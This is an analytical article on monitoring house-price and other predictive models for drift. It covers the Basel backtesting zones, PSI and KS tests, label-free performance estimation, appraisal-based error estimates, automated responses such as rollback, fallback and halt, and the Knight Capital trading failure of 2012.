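PITMonitor's slow response to local drift is a serious weakness for property companies. At 25 sales a week, 77 observations would take about three weeks and 1,919 nearly a year and a half. House-price drift may be larger or smaller than the drift in Farran's artificial data, so only the contrast between the two figures is likely to apply to property. When drift affects few observations, most ranks still look normal, so the monitor's bets add little evidence of drift. The monitor also ranks new observations against a record that comes to include the drifted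 ones, so they gradually stop looking unusual.

For the same reason, PITMonitor is slower to detect drift in a model that has been sound for years, and its later stakes are also tiny. Farran suggests resetting the histogram from time to time. An alarm may also mean that the model has improved, so someone has to look at the histogram before deciding what to do.

### How bank regulators count exceptions

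Banks have used a simpler monitor since the 1990s, and its rules also set out what happens after an alarm. A bank's value-at-risk is the daily loss it should exceed on only 1% of trading days if its risk model is right. Each day with a larger loss is an exception, and a sound model should produce two or three exceptions in a year of 250 trading days.

The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) divides backtesting results into green, yellow and red zones. The current rules call the yellow zone amber. The table gives the chance that a model falls into each zone, calculated from the error probabilities in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

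| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Sound model (1% of days) | Exceptions on 2% of days | On 3% of days | On 5% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 80.5% |

No single limit would work well. A limit of five exceptions would reject more than one sound model in ten, while a limit of ten would accept most models that produce exceptions three times as often as they should. The Committee therefore created a middle zone, where the evidence is unclear and the response is milder.

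According to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, a result in the green zone generally has no consequences. In the amber zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier, which increases the capital the bank must hold against its trading risks. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises it to 2.00, a third above the normal level, or may forbid the bank to use the model. The bank must also explain every exception. Because the rules fix these steps in advance, managers have less room to dismiss a bad result as bad luck.

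Two details of the banking rules would be useful to a company that buys houses. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a broken feed cannot improve the model's record. Banks also count exceptions twice, once using their actual profits and losses and once using those they would have made with the previous day's positions unchanged, and the larger count determines the zone. The second count tests the model without the effect of later trading, much as recording the model's original value separates its errors from those of an overlay.

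The test is slow, however. If a model's exceptions jumped from 1% to 5% of days, it would take about 100 trading days to collect five new ones. The test also counts a loss slightly above the value-at-risk the same as one ten times larger. The false-alarm rate of 10.8% applies to a single year. Over ten separate years, a sound model has a 68% chance of leaving the green zone at least once. After a false alarm, a bank usually only has to hold extra capital. A company that responded by halting house purchases would have to weigh the effect of a needless halt when setting its limit.

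### Drift in one city or price band

An average over all sales can hide a serious error in some of them. Suppose a company has 100 sales a week, 25 in each of four cities. The weekly standard error of the average valuation error is 1% in each city and 0.5% for all sales together. If the model starts to overvalue houses in one city by 1%, the overall average rises by 0.25%, or half a standard error. That city's own average rises by 1%, a full standard error.

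The company could run one CUSUM on all the sales or a separate one for each city. Four monitors raise four times as many false alarms, so the limit h has to be higher. With h = 6, each city has a false alarm every 2,553 weeks on average according to SAS's table, and the four together have one about every 638. With h = 5, the monitor for all the sales has one every 931 weeks, as before. The average detection times in weeks are:

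| Drift | One monitor for all sales | A monitor for each city |
|---|---|---|
| +1% in one city | 38 | 12.4 |
| +2% in one city | 10.4 | 4.7 |
| +2% in one city, −2% in another | no signal | 4.7 |
| +1% in all four cities | 4.0 | up to 12.4 |

Splitting the data by city makes local drift much easier to find and general drift harder to find. The 12.4 weeks in the last row is for a single city, and the first of the four alarms will usually come somewhat earlier. When errors in two cities cancel out, the overall average shows no drift, however many sales the company collects.

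Li found the same effect in an experiment on grading AI output. When a mild drop in quality affected only one topic, a single monitor for all topics never detected it, even when the system checked 30% of the items with its more expensive grader. Separate monitors for each topic detected the drop with the same amount of checking.

With 20 segments, each gambler in Li's betting monitors has to reach $400 instead of $20 to keep the overall false-alarm probability at 5%. This takes only about twice as long, because wealth grows by multiplication. The shortage of sales in each segment is a bigger problem than the correction for many segments. If the company divided its 100 weekly sales into 25 combinations of city and price band, each would have four sales a week and a standard error of 2.5%. A 2.5% drift in one of them would take as long to find as a 1% drift in a whole city. Even with h = 6,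 the 25 monitors would together raise a false alarm about every two years.

A sensible compromise is to keep the overall monitor and add a few segments in which the company can act separately, such as the cities where it sets its own spread. It should choose them in advance, because repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. An analyst who tests 20 segments of a sound model's sales at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to have drifted.

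The Basel Committee's bank rules also split the data this way, requiring a separate test for each trading desk. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 1% level, or more than 30 at the 2.5% level, must calculate its capital with a standard formula instead of the bank's model. The other desks can keep using their models. Both limits are nearly five times the number of exceptions a sound model should produce, so false alarms are rare even in a bank with many desks.

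## Detecting drift before prices are known

The tests described so far all require an outcome, such as a sale price or a day's trading loss. An iBuyer that has just signed a contract will wait months for the resale price, but it already has the house's characteristics, the model's estimate and the owner's answer to the offer. It can also watch what other sellers in the city are doing. The characteristics and estimates are the easiest of these to monitor but the least likely to reveal that prices have changed.

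### The population stability index

The population stability index, or PSI, measures how far the mix of cases has moved since the developer fitted the model. The analyst sorts the cases into groups, such as price bands or income bands, and calculates

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

where qⱼ is the share of cases in group j when the developer fitted the model and pⱼ is the share now. No term can be negative, so changes in different groups cannot cancel out. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the customary reading for credit scoring. A PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. According to Solozobov, the index is the most common monitoring measure in financial services, typically with an alarm at 0.2.

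In the earlier city, 30% of the houses for sale were large when the developer fitted the model. If that share rises to 50%, large houses contribute (0.5 − 0.3) × ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.102 and small houses contribute (0.5 − 0.7) × ln(0.5/0.7) = 0.067. The PSI is 0.17, a small change.

These thresholds are the same for any number of cases, although chance moves the PSI much more in small samples. Suppose an analyst uses ten equally common price bands and nothing has changed. With 100 houses a month, chance alone lifts the PSI above 0.1 more than a third of the time, but with 10,000 houses it seldom lifts the index above 0.002. If one band is empty, the formula gives infinity.

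The PSI is good at exposing data faults. When the data supplier in the earlier example began to count basements as living space, recorded floor areas rose by 10%, and a PSI on floor area would have jumped at once. But the index cannot distinguish a change in the houses from a change in how they are measured. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that runs a credit check on every potential customer for marketing purposes. Each of them then has one more enquiry on file, so a scoring model rates them as riskier, although nobody's risk has changed. After an alarm, the analyst should therefore check the data feed before the model.

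### A PSI of zero in a falling market

Now suppose that every house in the city loses 10% of its value while the mix of houses stays the same. The table compares this with two changes from the earlier example:

| Change | Share of large houses | PSI | Error, small houses | Error, large houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More large houses, same prices | 50% | 0.17 | 0% | 0% |
| Every house loses 10% | 30% | 0 | +11% | +11% |
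| More large houses, which lose 12.5% | 40% | 0.04 | 0% | +14% |

The index is highest in the one case where the model is still accurate. A PSI on the model's estimates would give the same three results, because the model calculates its estimates from the characteristics.

No test of the inputs alone can detect a change in P(Y|X) if P(X) stays the same. Solozobov (2026) explains in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* that any statistic calculated from X alone has a distribution that depends only on P(X), so a change in P(Y|X) alone does not affect it. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) at American Express accept the same limit in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*. They designed their test for very large data sets without outcomes, and its stated aim is only to detect a change in P(X). It can detect concept drift that comes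 with an input shift, but only by detecting the shift.

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) showed in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* that input monitors can miss a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. They built a simulator from a survey of mental health in technology companies and trained a classifier to predict who seeks treatment. They then weakened the link between one answer (whether a condition interferes with work) and treatment in 20 steps, without altering the answers themselves. The share of the classifier's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to 69%. Two of the three kinds of input monitor they reported gave no useful alarm. The third, which tracked the largest change among 22 inputs, crossed its threshold in 14 of the 21 samples, but the alarms began at the start and were unrelated to the size of the drift.

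A developer can also run their simulator before launch to find out how much a relation can weaken before the model becomes unacceptable. In this case, it could weaken by about a third. Among the five most influential inputs, only this one caused a failure when its link to treatment weakened by up to half. A property company could likewise find out which price relations its profits depend on, and check those first when outcomes arrive.

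The limit applies only to the inputs that the analyst monitors, which can include data the model does not use. A model that does not use how long nearby houses have been on the market will keep giving the same estimates when buyers disappear, but an analyst who tracks that figure separately may still notice the fall in demand.

### Harmless shifts that look significant

Large companies also have the opposite problem, because with enough data almost any shift is statistically significant. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Applied to house values, it finds the largest difference between last year and this year in the share of houses worth less than a given amount. Du Pisanie and colleagues apply the test to 100,000 customers whose share of men has risen from 50% to 50.5%. If the population had not changed, the chance of a gap at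 least this large would be 0.15%, so the test detects a shift, although few lenders would consider it important. The PSI for the same change is 0.0001.

Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022) found this in practice in *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*. They monitored three models that forecast sales of individual products at individual locations, comparing the inputs and forecasts in March 2022 with those from training. Sales figures arrived within a week, so they could check whether a shift in the data came with worse forecasts.

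With the KS test, a gap of 0.33 percentage points was enough for significance at the 5% level in the smallest data set, which had about 332,000 product–location pairs, and 0.05 points was enough in the largest, which had 13.5 million. Every test was highly significant, but forecast errors stayed stable and none of the shifts mattered to the business. On one day the gap in the forecasts reached 6.5 points, though the two curves still had nearly the same shape. If nothing had changed, the probability of a gap that large would have been less than 10⁻¹⁶.

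This is strong evidence that statistical significance is a poor alarm at that scale. Eck and colleagues had hoped to learn whether input shifts can warn that a model is getting worse, but their evidence on that question is weaker because their data covered only one to four weeks and no model got worse. *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (2022) partly answers the question. In its tests on eight public data sets, the KS test and the PSI easily identified shifts but failed to show when performance fell, and they raised too many false alarms.

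A better alarm for inputs uses the size of the change. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest measuring the overlap between the old and new distributions. To calculate it, they add up the smaller of the two shares for each group. If large houses go from 30% to 50% of sales, other houses go from 70% to 50%, and the overlap is 30% + 50% = 80%. Managers can understand that figure without knowing statistics, but it doesn't measure changes in prices.

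### Estimating the error without outcomes

Some methods also use a shift in the inputs to estimate the model's current error. The simplest is importance weighting. When large houses go from 30% to 50% of the total, the analyst takes the old sales, for which prices are known, and gives each large house a weight of 0.5/0.3 and each small one a weight of 0.5/0.7. With the earlier errors of 2% on small houses and 8% on large ones, the analyst can estimate before any new house sells that the average error has risen from 3.8% to 5%.

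Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) is a method from NannyML, which makes open-source monitoring software. It works for classifiers, which sort cases into classes such as "will default" and "will repay". NannyML's *Estimation of Performance of the Monitored Model* describes how CBPE uses the confidence score that the model gives with each prediction. If a lender approves 1,000 applicants with an average predicted default risk of 4%, it should expect 960 of them to repay. CBPE therefore estimates 96% accuracy on these loans on the day the lender makes them.

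The calculation is correct if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 4% of borrowers with a predicted risk of 4% default. If a recession doubles the true rate to 8% but the applicants' data look the same, accuracy falls to 92%. CBPE still gives 96%, because it uses probabilities from the model, which is no longer calibrated. Solozobov notes that this bias usually overstates the model's performance just when the lender most needs an accurate figure.

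A house-price model usually gives a price without a probability, so CBPE has nothing to work with. NannyML's *Inventing Performance Estimation for Regression* recounts that its developers needed about another year to find a method for such models. The result, direct loss estimation, has three steps:

1. For each past sale, the analyst calculates the size of the valuation model's error.
2. A second model learns to predict that error from the characteristics of the house.
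3. The second model predicts the error on each newly valued house, and the analyst averages the predictions.

NannyML's *Estimating Performance for Regression* demonstrates the method on artificial data about used-car prices, with inputs such as age, mileage and number of accidents. House valuation is a similar task, and the method can find types of house that the model values poorly but that an analyst would not think to define as a group, such as old houses with large gardens.

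But the second model learned the size of past errors. If every house loses 10% of its value and the mix of houses stays the same, it still predicts an average error of 3.8%, while the valuation model overvalues houses by about 11%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that performance estimation methods share the assumption that P(Y|X) has not changed. These methods are useful for judging how much harm an input shift has done, but a company can't rely on them to detect a market downturn, because a downturn changes P(Y|X).

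### Solozobov's two experiments

In April 2026 Solozobov tested how much input monitors can detect, using 590,540 online card transactions of which 3.5% were fraudulent. The data cover 182 days. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days and monitored the next five 30-day periods with three measures, which were the PSI of the model's scores, the PSI of 52 inputs and the model's uncertainty. The test compared an undisturbed run with three kinds of artificial drift:

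| Drift | What Solozobov changed | Periods detected |
|---|---|---|
| Input shift | Added growing random noise to three inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Mixed | Added noise and reversed 3% to 30% of outcomes | 5 of 5 |
| Concept drift | Relabelled frauds as legitimate until only 0.2% of transactions counted as fraud | 0 of 5 |

In the concept-drift run, the monitors' measures were all the same as in the undisturbed run, while the model's F1 score fell from 0.16 to under 0.01. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model catches most frauds without flagging many honest payments.) The measures could not have changed, because the monitors use only the inputs and Solozobov left those alone. The result confirms that the software works as the theory predicts, but it doesn't show how often real drift leaves the inputs unchanged.

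The perfect score for input shift is also less impressive than it looks. In the first period, the noise set off the monitors but barely changed the model's F1 score (0.179 with the noise, 0.178 without), so a company would call it a false alarm. Solozobov also counted a detection when the combined monitoring score fell noticeably below its value in the undisturbed run. A company can't make that comparison because it has no undisturbed copy of its own market.

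The experiment used fraud data rather than valuations. Fraudsters try to make their payments look normal, so fraud can change while the model's inputs stay the same. House sellers have less control over what the records contain, and a housing downturn often changes which houses come up for sale. Input monitors may therefore detect some downturns indirectly, but the experiment can't be used to estimate how many.

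Solozobov's second experiment used 1.37 million loans that the US lender Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. Reversing up to a quarter of the outcomes again had no effect on any monitor. In the unaltered data, with a model fitted to 2008 loans, the PSI of the inputs was above 0.5 in every later year, and all four monitors were past their thresholds from 2012. The alert was then already at its highest level, so it did not change as the default rate rose from 16% in 2012 to 27% in 2017.

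Few lenders would keep a model for ten years without refitting it, and Solozobov describes the design as a stress test. Comparing each year's applicants with the previous year's would have set off the alarm less often, but a slow shift would then look small every year, even if the applicants had become very different from those the model was built for.

### Signals that carry fresh market information

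To detect a change in prices, a company needs information that depends on what buyers will pay now. The housing market produces a good deal of it before a sale closes:

| Signal | When the company can see it | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' acceptance of offers | Within days of the offer | Keener owners, a rival that stops buying |
| Cuts to asking prices | The same day | Sellers who started too high |
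| Share of new listings with a buyer within 30 days | After 30 days | The season, the mix of houses |
| Agreed prices on the company's own resales | When the buyer signs | Small numbers, quick sales coming first |
| Prices of other people's sales | About 5 or 6 weeks after the buyer signs | Foreclosures and other unusual sales |

Fu and colleagues observed the last delay in the Boston and Pittsburgh sales they tracked. An iBuyer can avoid this delay for its own houses by treating the agreed price as a provisional outcome and correcting it if the deal falls through.

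The average time on the market is misleading when it counts only houses that have sold. If ten houses go on sale, five sell in 20 days and five are still unsold after 90, the average is 20 days, which looks healthy. The share of houses that find a buyer within 30 days is calculated from all listings, including the unsold ones. If that share is normally 50% and drops to 35% among 200 new listings, the fall is more than four standard errors, and the company can see it a month after listing the houses.

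A signal that is available quickly is of little use if it is slow to move. Owners tend to hold out for last year's price at first, so houses should start to sit unsold first, then asking prices should fall, and then recorded sale prices. The acceptance rate might move at any point, depending on when owners notice the change. This order is plausible, but solid figures for how many weeks each signal leads are hard to find, and the lead probably differs between cities and downturns.

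At Zillow Offers, for example, purchases had already doubled when the company reported its results in early August 2021. RBC's analysis of its asking prices followed on October 4, and the write-down on November 2. Acceptances therefore gave about three months' warning of the write-down, and asking prices about one. But the alleged overlays raised acceptances too, so the earlier warning may reflect Zillow's offers more than the market.

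A company can use its own records to measure how far ahead of resale prices each signal moves. For a past downturn, such as the one in 2022, it can compare the week when each signal left its normal range with the week when resale prices would have set off its alarm. One or two downturns give only a rough estimate, but checking the records would at least reveal any signal that never moved or that moved every spring.

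Lenders can use early missed payments to detect drift before they know how many loans will default. Suppose 400 of every 10,000 loans normally default, 40 of them within six months. If a new group of 10,000 has 60 defaults after six months, the lender can project 600 in total. Chance would typically move the early count by about six, so an excess of 20 deserves attention. Solozobov warns that this projection fails if the timing of outcomes changes, as it did when lenders let borrowers postpone payments in 2020.

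For securities that seldom trade, the closest substitute for a trade price is a dealer's quote. A quote is weaker evidence than a trade unless the dealer will honour it for a useful amount, and it may be old. Cohen and colleagues mention stale quotes that a data set lists as live, so the analyst should check the time of each quote before treating a gap as drift. Option prices must also obey certain rules whatever the market does, so a model that breaks one is wrong, and the error can be detected before the outcome is known. For instance, the right to buy a share at $90 cannot be worth less than the right to buy it at $100 on the same date.

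### Rival valuations and a simple model in parallel

An iBuyer can also compare its valuations with another company's, such as Zillow's Zestimates. The gap on a single house is weak evidence of drift, because the Zestimate's median error for homes off the market is 7.2%. The average gap over 1,000 houses is much steadier. If it moves from zero to 3% in a month, one of the two models has changed or fallen behind the market, but the iBuyer can't tell which from the gap alone.

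The comparison fails when both models are wrong in the same way. Rival companies train their models on the same recorded sales, so a sudden fall in prices can leave all their valuations too high by the same amount. Solozobov makes this point about models in general, adding that a second model trained on the same biased data will agree with the first. A parallel model is therefore most useful when it uses newer or different information, even if it is cruder.

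Suppose an iBuyer's main model is trained on closed sales. The company could run a simpler model alongside it that updates each house's last sale price using a local index of asking prices for houses that found a buyer in the past two weeks. The simpler model would leave out a new kitchen and much else, so the two estimates for a house might typically differ by 8%. Over 200 houses, though, the standard error of the average gap would be only 0.6%. If the main model's values rose to an average of 3% above the simpler model's, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

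Simple models can also be accurate. Cohen and colleagues describe a test of 16 models for hedging options, which means offsetting their risk by trading the underlying asset. A fixed rule that multiplied the standard Black–Scholes answer by 0.9 for one type of option and 1.1 for the other beat 14 of them, including all the neural networks, when traders adjusted their hedges daily. The test left out trading costs and covered a single period, so it doesn't prove that simple rules are better, but a company shouldn't assume that a complicated model is right whenever it disagrees with a simple one.

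Solozobov rates input monitors as unable to detect concept drift, and early outcomes, operational signals and disagreement between models as moderately able to detect it. The reasoning is sound, but the ratings are Solozobov's own judgement, and neither experiment tested any of these three kinds of signal.

### Correcting many estimates with a few true outcomes

A company can do better than watching such signals separately if it can obtain even a few true outcomes. Prediction-powered risk monitoring, the 2026 method of Zhang and colleagues, uses a second model to guess the outcome of every case and then measures how wrong those guesses are on a small sample. In its basic form, the estimate is

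estimated error = A + (B − C)

- **A** is the average error on the cases without outcomes, using the guessed outcomes.
- **B** is the average error on the cases with true outcomes.
- **C** is the average error on those same cases, using the guessed outcomes.

If the guesses make the monitored model look two points better than it is, B − C will be about two points, and adding it removes the bias. This works even if the guesses are poor or have drifted, because the sample is recent. Direct loss estimation has no recent outcomes with which to correct its estimates.

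Poor guesses still add noise, so Zhang and colleagues multiply both A and C by a weight, η. They set η from earlier data, based on how closely errors calculated from guesses have matched true errors. If the two have been unrelated, η falls to zero and only the true outcomes count. They then place an anytime-valid bound around the result, so the limit on false alarms holds however poor the guesses are.

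Their experiments gave the monitor one true outcome for every 15 cases without one. In the first, they gradually blurred the images that a classifier had to identify with random noise. In the second, they gave a language model harder questions from step 200 onwards. The figures are approximate average steps:

| | Error passes the limit | Alarm, true outcomes only | Alarm, with guesses added |
|---|---|---|---|
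| Image classifier | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Language model | 280 | 530 | 500 |

The guesses shortened the detection delay by 20% in one test and 12% in the other, a modest gain for 15 times as many cases. Better guesses helped more. The alarm on the language model came at step 450 with the strongest of five guessing models and at step 509 with the weakest. A monitor that used guesses alone raised no alarm in the image test. The few true outcomes therefore contributed more to detection than the guesses did, and a company that can afford more of them should probably buy them before improving its guesses. Zhang and colleagues did not test the method on prices.

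### Appraisals as early outcomes

For houses, a fresh appraisal could substitute for the resale price, since an appraiser can report within a week or two, long before the house resells. Suppose a company values 1,000 houses in a month, picks 50 of them at random and pays for an independent appraisal of each. The simple parallel model supplies the guesses for all 1,000.

On the 950 houses without an appraisal, the main model is on average 1% above the simple model. On the 50 others, it is 1.5% above the simple model but 4% above the appraisals. The estimated overvaluation is

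1% + (4% − 1.5%) = 3.5%

The simple model had missed most of the problem, perhaps because asking prices were slow to fall, and the appraisals corrected it.

The guesses also make the estimate more precise. Suppose the standard deviation across houses is 8% for the gap between the main model and the appraisals, 7% for the gap between the two models, and 5% for the difference between these gaps. The appraisals alone would give a standard error of 8%/√50 = 1.13%, while the combined estimate has a standard error of √(5²/50 + 7²/950) = 0.74%. The company would need about 116 appraisals to get that precision without the guesses.

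If an appraisal costs $500, a sample of 50 costs $25,000. A company that buys 25 houses a week at $300,000 each and overvalues them by 3% loses about $225,000 a week, so the sample would pay for itself if it exposed the error one day sooner.

The company has to draw the sample at random. If analysts send the appraiser only the houses that look suspicious, B − C will exaggerate the error on the rest. The company can sample from all valuations to measure the model's general error, or from accepted offers to include the effect of adverse selection and get closer to what it will lose. Accepted offers are also easier to sample, because an owner who has refused has no reason to let an appraiser in.

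The formal guarantee on false alarms again requires a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of houses overvalued by more than 10%. But the guarantee would then apply to overvaluation relative to the appraisals, which are imperfect outcomes for several reasons.

The most serious problem is that appraisers also rely on past sales. If prices are falling by 1% a month and an appraiser compares the house with sales agreed three months ago, without adjusting for the fall, the appraisal will be about 3% too high. The 3.5% in the example should then be about 6.5%. More appraisals would not remove this error, because all of them share it. The company should ask appraisers to compare the house with ones that have just found a buyer, and to state how they adjusted for time.

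An appraiser who knows the company's offer may choose a figure close to it, which would hide the error the company is looking for. The company should therefore withhold both the offer and the model's estimate from appraisers. Random differences between appraisers matter less, since they average out and the standard error already includes them.

Finally, an appraisal estimates what a house is worth today. It can show that the model overvalues houses now, but not that the company has forecast 5% growth before resale when prices will rise only 2%. As at Zillow, the growth forecast needs its own check against newly agreed prices. The company should also keep every appraisal until the house resells and compare it with the resale price, to learn how far appraisals usually miss and in which direction. If appraisals have typically been 2% above the resale price, the company can add two points to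 the next month's estimate of overvaluation, as long as the market is not falling faster than it was when those houses sold.

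## Ways to stop automated decisions

When appraisals suggest that a company overvalues houses by 3.5%, it could stop buying immediately, lower its offers, buy fewer houses, or have an analyst check each one. Each choice leaves different parts of the system running and different losses possible.

### Seven responses

| Response | What keeps running | Loss that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Everything, at the same prices | The whole loss, until someone acts |
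| Wider safety margin | Automated offers, at lower prices | Loss from any drift larger than the extra margin |
| Exposure limit | Automated offers, up to a cap | The same loss per house, on fewer houses |
| Human review | The model, with a person approving each offer | Errors that the reviewer shares with the model |
| Rollback | An earlier version of the model | Whatever the earlier version gets wrong |
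| Fallback | A simpler model, fixed rule or human process | The fallback's own errors |
| Full halt | No new offers, though the model may still value houses | Losses on houses already owned or under contract |

A wider margin works well if the company knows how far prices have moved. In the earlier example with well-informed owners, a 3% market fall raised acceptance from 34% to 58% and the loss per house from 0.3% to 1.4%. If the company then raises its fee from 5% to 8%, both figures return to their levels before the fall. But if prices have fallen by 6%, the company again loses 1.4% per house even with the 8% fee.

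An exposure limit doesn't require that knowledge. Making 500 offers instead of 1,000 cuts the company's expected loss after the 3% fall from $2.39 million to about $1.2 million, but the company still loses 1.4% on each house it buys.

Reviewing every offer by hand takes a large staff. Zillow bought from about 10% of serious sellers. At that rate, a company that signs 76 contracts a day, as Opendoor did in the second quarter of 2026, might make 760 offers a day. If each check took an hour, the company would need 95 full-time analysts. It would need about ten if they checked only the offers that owners had accepted, before the company signed. The analysts would also need newer evidence than the model has, such as prices agreed in the past two weeks, or they would repeat its mistake.

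Rollback suits a faulty new release or a model retrained on bad data. In a falling market, it makes overvaluation worse. If prices are dropping by 1% a month, a version fitted two months earlier will overvalue houses by another two percentage points.

A fallback can also do worse than the model it replaces. Suppose the simpler model is right on average, but its errors have a standard deviation of 8% instead of 5%. With the 5% fee, well-informed owners accept about 40% of its offers, and the average error on their houses is 7.7%. The company loses 2.7% on each house, nearly twice what it lost with the drifted model. To break even, it would have to charge about 19%, and only about 2% of owners would accept. Real owners are less well informed, so the actual loss is smaller. Still, a company should test its fallback on past offers before relying on it. If the fallback fails, a full halt is safer.

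### Retrain, alert or roll back

Researchers have begun to test software that chooses among such responses. Sadeghian and colleagues' system, called RAR for Retrain-Alert-Rollback, is always in one of five states:

| State | Which model decides | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | The current model | Retraining or an alert, if there are signs of drift |
| First trial | The new model for 20% of cases, the old one for the rest | After 300 outcomes, the second trial or a rollback |
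| Second trial | The new model | After 600 more outcomes, promotion or a return to the old model |
| Soft hold | The old model | No retraining for 1,500 cases, unless accuracy falls very sharply |
| Hard hold | The old model | No retraining for 5,000 cases, or until 200 in a row look clean |

RAR retrains only if a detector has signalled drift, at least 70% of the outcomes in the training window have arrived, and the current model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If a detector has signalled drift but either of the other conditions is not met, RAR raises an alert and keeps the current model in use. During a trial, RAR rolls back if the new model does clearly worse than the old one, or worse than always guessing the most common answer. A rollback for either reason leads to a soft hold, while a rollback because the input data look corrupt leads to a hard hold.

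Sadeghian and colleagues ran RAR on 13 data streams. Eight were real, with data on electricity, flights, weather and insects among other things, and the researchers made the other five by adding drift or corruption to real data. They compared RAR with six simpler policies:

- never respond
- retrain on a fixed schedule
- retrain whenever the detector fires
- only raise alerts
- retrain with trials and rollback, but without alerts
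- retrain when the expected gain exceeds the cost.

The score was the number of correct predictions minus the cost of each action.

The results contradicted their prediction that RAR would be the best policy almost everywhere. When a retrain was weighted the same as one wrong prediction, either scheduled or detector-triggered retraining had the best average score on every stream, counting one near-tie. RAR clearly beat detector-triggered retraining on only three streams. Removing RAR's trials, which also removed its rollbacks, raised its score on 11 of the 13 streams.

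RAR did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams, it beat all three alternatives (scheduled retraining, detector-triggered retraining and no response) within a certain range of retraining costs. Depending on the stream, that range began where one retrain cost as much as 41 to 237 wrong predictions. If a wrong prediction means overpaying $9,000 for a house, a retrain would have to cost at least about $370,000 for RAR to beat all three, which is probably more than most property companies spend on one. RAR also did less unnecessary retraining. On one stream, it retrained 60 times over 30 runs before the artificial drift began, compared with 510 times for detector-triggered retraining.

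RAR's slowness is another obstacle. With the default settings, it needs about 6,390 cases to get from the start of drift to a fully tested new model. A company that buys 100 houses a week would take more than a year to reach that number.

The study doesn't test a halt, because a model keeps making decisions in all five states and the two holds stop only retraining. All 13 streams involved sorting cases into classes, and the researchers left predicting amounts such as prices to future work.

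### Handing decisions to a fallback

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) tests a controller, Drift2Act, that comes closer to a halt. It has seven possible actions, each with a cost in arbitrary units: do nothing (0), recalibrate the model's probabilities (0.2), adjust the model to recent inputs (1), request outcomes (0.05 each), retrain (12), roll back (1.5) or hand cases to a fallback such as human review (0.3).

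The controller regularly obtains the outcomes of a random sample of recent cases and uses them to calculate an upper bound on the model's error rate. If the bound is 20% or less, the model stays in use, and the controller chooses among the actions that need few resources. If the bound is higher, the controller immediately sends cases to the fallback and schedules a rollback, or a retrain if the last rollback was too recent.

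Drift2Act's rule stops a company from buying when there are too few outcomes to show that the model is good. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test raises an alarm only when a lower bound passes the limit, so a company that follows it keeps buying unless the outcomes show that the model is bad.

Lamaakal and colleagues ran the controller on three streams of images and counted the steps on which the error rate was above 20%:

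| Stream | Alarms only | Controller without the 20% rule | Full controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital tissue images | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Pictures in several styles | 63 | 11 | 1 |
| Small images with artificial drift | 52 | 8 | 0 |

Most of the improvement came from taking any action at all, and the 20% rule removed nearly all of the remaining violations. But the error rate excludes mistakes in the cases that the controller hands to the fallback, and each handover carries the same 0.3-unit penalty however much business it loses. A company that refused every difficult house would therefore score well on this measure.

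The published formula also doesn't fit the reported results. The controller requests at most 64 outcomes at a time, and at that sample size the formula adds a margin of about 31 percentage points to the observed error rate. Even a sample with no errors would exceed the 20% limit, so the controller should have been handing cases over constantly. Yet Lamaakal and colleagues report unnecessary interventions on only 9% to 13% of steps. Taken literally, the formula requires about 180 outcomes with no errors, or about 880 if the error rate is 10%, before automated decisions can continue. At $500 an appraisal, 880 outcomes would cost a home buyer $440,000.

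### Knight Capital, August 2012

The best-documented failure to stop an automated system is that of Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that lost more than $460 million because of a software fault in its order router. Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so the case is useful here even though it did not involve drift. The router did not estimate what shares were worth, and the market had not changed. The account below comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

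Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on August 1. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on the servers. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody had tested the function since.

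A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require anyone to check. When trading opened on August 1, orders that used the switch activated Power Peg on that server, and without its counter it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading.

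Staff had several chances to catch the problem. At about 8:01 that morning, well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to the router. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

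Technicians then tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. Before they had found the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. If they had disconnected the router first, a wrong guess about the cause would only have delayed the repair. Knight would still have had to close the positions it had already taken.

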